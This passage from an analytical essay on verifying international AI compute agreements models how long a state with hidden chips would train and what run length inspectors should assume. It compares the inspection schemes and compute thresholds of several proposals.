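L = (1/(d + h)) ln(1 + (d + h)/g_S)

The programme can then risk a longer run, because if it is caught it loses only the work it had yet to do. This ignores any punishment for the violation, which would be a reason for a shorter run or none at all.

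### What the state is trying to achieve

The analysis so far assumes that the programme maximises expected effective compute. Under this objective, a 50% chance of a model with twice the compute is as good as a guaranteed model with the original amount, so the best run can carry a high risk of discovery. In the base case, the best run has a 43% chance of being discovered with 1.2-fold progress and a 19% chance with threefold progress.

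Many states would reject that gamble, because doubling the compute produces a model that is only moderately better. Suppose instead that the value of a model is proportional to the logarithm of its effective compute, measured from the smallest amount that would be of any use to the state. Let M be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the compute of the best run and that minimum. Discovery now costs the programme M times as much relative to the benefit of extra training, and the condition for the best length becomes

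d/(e^(dL) − 1) = g_S + M h

If the best run provides 100 times the useful minimum, M is 4.6. At a discovery rate of h = 0.3, that run lasts less than eight months, even if algorithms improve only 1.2-fold a year. If the best run provides ten times the minimum, it lasts 13 months. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but any state that strongly prefers a modest success to a large gamble will train for well under the two or three years that the original formula gives. If h is 0.1 and M is 4.6, though, the state should still train for about a year and a half.

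Assuming a fixed deadline is also questionable. Scher and colleagues think their agreement might need to last for decades. A programme with a deadline in twenty years and a detection rate of 0.15 a year from holding its chips would have only a 5% chance of keeping them hidden until then, so it would have to choose its own date.

One possibility is that it needs a particular capability and wants the best chance of reaching it. Astral Codex Ten uses this framing for *AI 2040* in asking how long a hidden share of the world's compute would take to give a state a decisive advantage. For a single run, let K be the number of years the stock would need to reach the target with today's methods, ignoring chip failures. If the programme waits S years, the run takes

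L = K e^(−g_S S)

The programme faces the holding risk for S + L years and the running risk for L years. To maximise its chance of finishing, it should minimise

h_hold (S + L) + h_run L

A short delay adds to S but shortens the run at the rate g_S L. Setting the total change to zero gives

L = (1/g_S) × h_hold/(h_hold + h_run)

The best run length depends on the rate of progress and the share of risk that comes from holding the chips, but not on the overall level of risk. If that share is one half, the best run lasts 5.5 months when progress is threefold a year and 2.7 years when it is 1.2-fold a year. A programme that could reach its target in less than the best run length should start immediately.

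Suppose a target would need three years of training with today's methods, and both risks are 0.15. With threefold progress, the programme should wait about 21 months and then train for five and a half months, which raises its chance of success from 41% if it starts at once to 67%. With 1.2-fold progress, waiting barely helps, and the chance stays at 41%.

If the state cares only about reaching the target early and ignores the risk of discovery, the best length is 1/g_S, as for a fixed deadline without risk or failures. With threefold progress, the programme would wait 13 months, train for 11 and finish after two years.

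A state with no deadline or target might instead want to maximise its expected effective compute. It gains by waiting as long as methods improve faster than the holding risk accumulates (g_S > h_hold). With threefold progress, the programme would keep waiting until something else forced it to act. With 1.2-fold progress, g_S is 0.18, so at a holding risk of 0.15 another year's delay adds only 3% to expected effective compute. At a holding risk of 0.2, delay reduces expected effective compute, so the programme should begin at once. If running the chips adds a further 0.1 to the risk, its best run lasts 2.9 years.

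## What run length inspectors should assume

A state that hides chips decides how long to train, and inspectors have to guess how long that will be. Its best run could last eight months or three years, depending mostly on how fast its methods improve. How much a wrong guess matters depends on whether the state has declared the chips.

### Declared chips

In Shavit's scheme of random inspections, each chip logs fingerprints of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors check a sample of chips for tampering and ask the owner to explain every fingerprint in their logs. One fingerprint from an illegal run is enough to expose the run.

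Suppose an owner has C chips, each with a speed of v FLOP per day, and carries out an illegal run of H FLOP over L days. The run needs at least H/(vL) chips. If each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average and inspectors visit every m days, the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one by the first visit is 1 − e^(−fm). A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability

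q = H/(vLC) × (1 − e^(−fm))

The chance that n inspections all miss the run is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the probability of detection that inspectors want, gives n = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). Inspectors can spread these over the L/m visits during the run, so the number of chips to inspect per visit is

s = (m/L) × ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q)

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. With a fingerprint every ten days on average and a visit every 30 days, 95% of those chips will have saved one by the first visit, so q is 0.00314 × 0.95, or 0.00298. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need to examine 771 chips over the year, about 63 per visit.

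Spreading the run over more time hardly changes the rate at which inspectors must check chips. They would need to check chips at a rate of 758 a year if the owner used 3,800 chips for 30 days, and 772 a year if the owner used 105 chips for three years. Shavit also proves that using more chips for less time never helps the owner.

The formula guarantees the chosen chance of detection only for runs that reach 2H. A fingerprint saved before the run passes H does not show that the run went past H, because the owner could have stopped there. Inspectors can set H at half the legal limit so that the guarantee covers every run that reaches the limit.

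The compute limit affects inspectors' workload far more than run length does. Shavit estimated that policing runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP on ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. Applying the same formula to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 gives 1.2 million inspections a year, which would take about 1,200 inspectors.

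Run length matters more when inspectors can explain only part of what declared chips have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its chips' work, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that too little chip time is unexplained for a violation to have occurred. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 80 H100s a year. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would have to account for 99.92% of its chip time to rule out such a run within one year, and 99.97% to rule out one spread over three years.

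Neither method covers chips that a state has not declared. Shavit acknowledges that governments may be unable to locate many chips already sold, and that these chips limit how small a training run inspectors can reliably detect. That limit also depends on the run length inspectors assume.

### Small clusters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Using 8-bit assumptions they call "realistic but optimistic", they calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors should use these times instead of the 18 days and five years for 16-bit arithmetic, because the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

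Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to reach the lower limit using undeclared chips but "somewhat impractical" to reach the upper one. They also chose 16 H100s as the chip limit because few individuals own that many, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because smaller clusters are harder to find. They think the chip limit might have to fall to eight, the number in a typical AI server.

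A two-year training run may be impractical for a company, but the draft agreement would also ban research into better training methods. If the ban works, a state gains little by waiting for better methods, and a run of two years or more can be its best option. The assumption behind the 16-chip limit is therefore least likely to hold when the rest of the agreement works.

The consequences might still be small. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous models. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that limit. A state willing to break the agreement would probably hide far more than 16 chips. It could also try to link many small clusters, and MIRI added a memory limit in April 2026 to make this harder.

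Existing models are a bigger problem. The draft would forbid anyone from using more than 10²³ FLOP to train a pre-agreement model further. By the same calculation, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, so a violator would not need a long run. For the run to take two years, the agreement would have to limit unmonitored clusters to one or two H100s. Developers have openly released the weights of many existing models, so a violator would not need to steal one.

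Other proposals imply very different run lengths. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in two more plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Both would require a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁷. Dividing these limits by the fastest hardware that each plan leaves unregulated gives the time a violator would need at full speed:

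| Proposal | Fastest unregulated hardware | Time to reach a regulated run | Time to reach a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 116 days | 32 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second (16 H100s) | 7.3 days | 2 years |

At 40% utilisation, all these times would be two and a half times as long. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limits, but unregulated hardware could reach a prohibited run soonest under their plan. Their limit on training runs is a thousand times lower than in the other plans, but their limit on hardware is only about 6 to 60 times lower. The hardware limit is harder to lower because clusters of a few chips are hard to find. Under the other two plans, no run of plausible length on unregulated hardware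 would be large enough to be prohibited.

### What 100,000 hidden chips could do

At 40% utilisation, a hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, and one of 1,000 would pass it in a month. The run length that inspectors assume then determines their estimate of how far beyond the limit the state could go.

The next table assumes an attrition rate of 0.09 a year. The last two columns give effective compute in terms of today's methods. They assume that every run ends three years from now and keeps the method it started with, and that idle chips do not fail.

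| Length of run | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Effective compute, methods improve threefold a year | Effective compute, methods improve 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 | 9.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| One year | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Three years | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.6 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |

Even the six-month run would be larger than Grok 4's, which is still the largest on Epoch AI's list. The three-year run would be two and a half times as large as the guess in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* for the largest models of 2026.

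Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, but wear reduces the three-year total by only about 12%.

More FLOP does not always mean a better model. If methods improve threefold a year, the three-year run yields less than a third as much effective compute as the one-year run, because its method is two years older. If methods improve only 1.2-fold a year, it yields almost twice as much. In this example, an inspector who assumes a one-year run would underestimate the three-year run's effective compute by a factor of about two if methods improve 1.2-fold a year, or 2.7 if they stop improving. Mertens and colleagues estimate that doubling effective compute would raise an MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 56%.

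Short delays also matter with this many chips. The draft agreement gives states 120 days to declare their clusters, and 100,000 H100s could perform 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, nearly as much as training Grok 4 took. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative schedule that would put clusters above 100,000 chips under monitoring within ten days. That would cut the total to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still 34 times the limit.

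### The cost of a wrong assumption

If inspectors assume too short a run, they may stop searching while enough chips remain hidden for a violation. If they assume too long a run, they have to look for smaller sites, which takes more intrusive methods. The table shows how many H100s would be enough for a run of each size, again allowing for wear.

| Run to rule out | If it lasts six months | If it lasts one year | If it lasts three years |
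|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 84 | 30 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 840 | 300 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 8,400 | 3,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 84,000 | 30,000 |

The assumed run length matters most for runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellites can usually find an unconcealed site with 10,000 H100s, so they might be enough to detect a six-month run. They might miss the 8,400 chips of a one-year run, and would be less likely to find the 3,000 chips of a three-year run. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that sites of around 1,000 chips tend to use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

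For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, satellites are little help whatever run length inspectors assume, because about 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. Inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and visits, and would need to do more of this work to find the 30 chips of a longer run than the 160 of a shorter one. At 10²⁷ FLOP, even a three-year run needs enough chips for inspectors to find by satellite, unless the state actively hides them.

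Scher and Thiergart write that extending monitoring to consumer hardware could violate people's privacy, and that extending it to military data centres could create security risks. Repeating part of a developer's work to check it is also more invasive than using security cameras, because it reveals much more. Scher and Thiergart expect the dangers of AI to outweigh these drawbacks in most cases, but a government less worried about those dangers might refuse to sign an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that legal and commercial objections could limit inspections before technical problems do.

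Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for data centres, partly because more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. Tracking a chip costs the same whether a violator would train for one year or three. If inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, so a more cautious assumption about run length mostly means a more thorough search at the start.

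A longer run is also more likely to be discovered. But inspectors should not simply subtract this risk from their estimate of what a hidden stock could do, because a run that escapes discovery still delivers its full amount of computation.

For an agreement that restricts research, three years is the safer assumption. It raises the estimated FLOP 2.7-fold compared with one year, which is a small increase next to the 50-fold difference between estimates of the hidden stock. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months would be a poor choice because it applies to developers who can get better chips and methods by waiting. For 100,000 hidden H100s, it gives 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over a quarter of the three-year total.

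If methods available to the state keep improving threefold a year, a one-year run is a better assumption for estimating the most capable model it could train. But faster progress also means the state needs fewer chips each year to reach the same capability. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. At that pace, a year of progress helps a violator more than extending the run from one year to three.

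Each year, inspectors could also update the run length they assume, because a secret run that starts when the agreement takes effect can have lasted at most one year by the first anniversary and three by the third. On 100,000 H100s, such a run could have performed at most 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year, 3.3 × 10²⁷ after three and 5.0 × 10²⁷ after five. Inspectors could add to these totals any training the state might have done before the agreement began.
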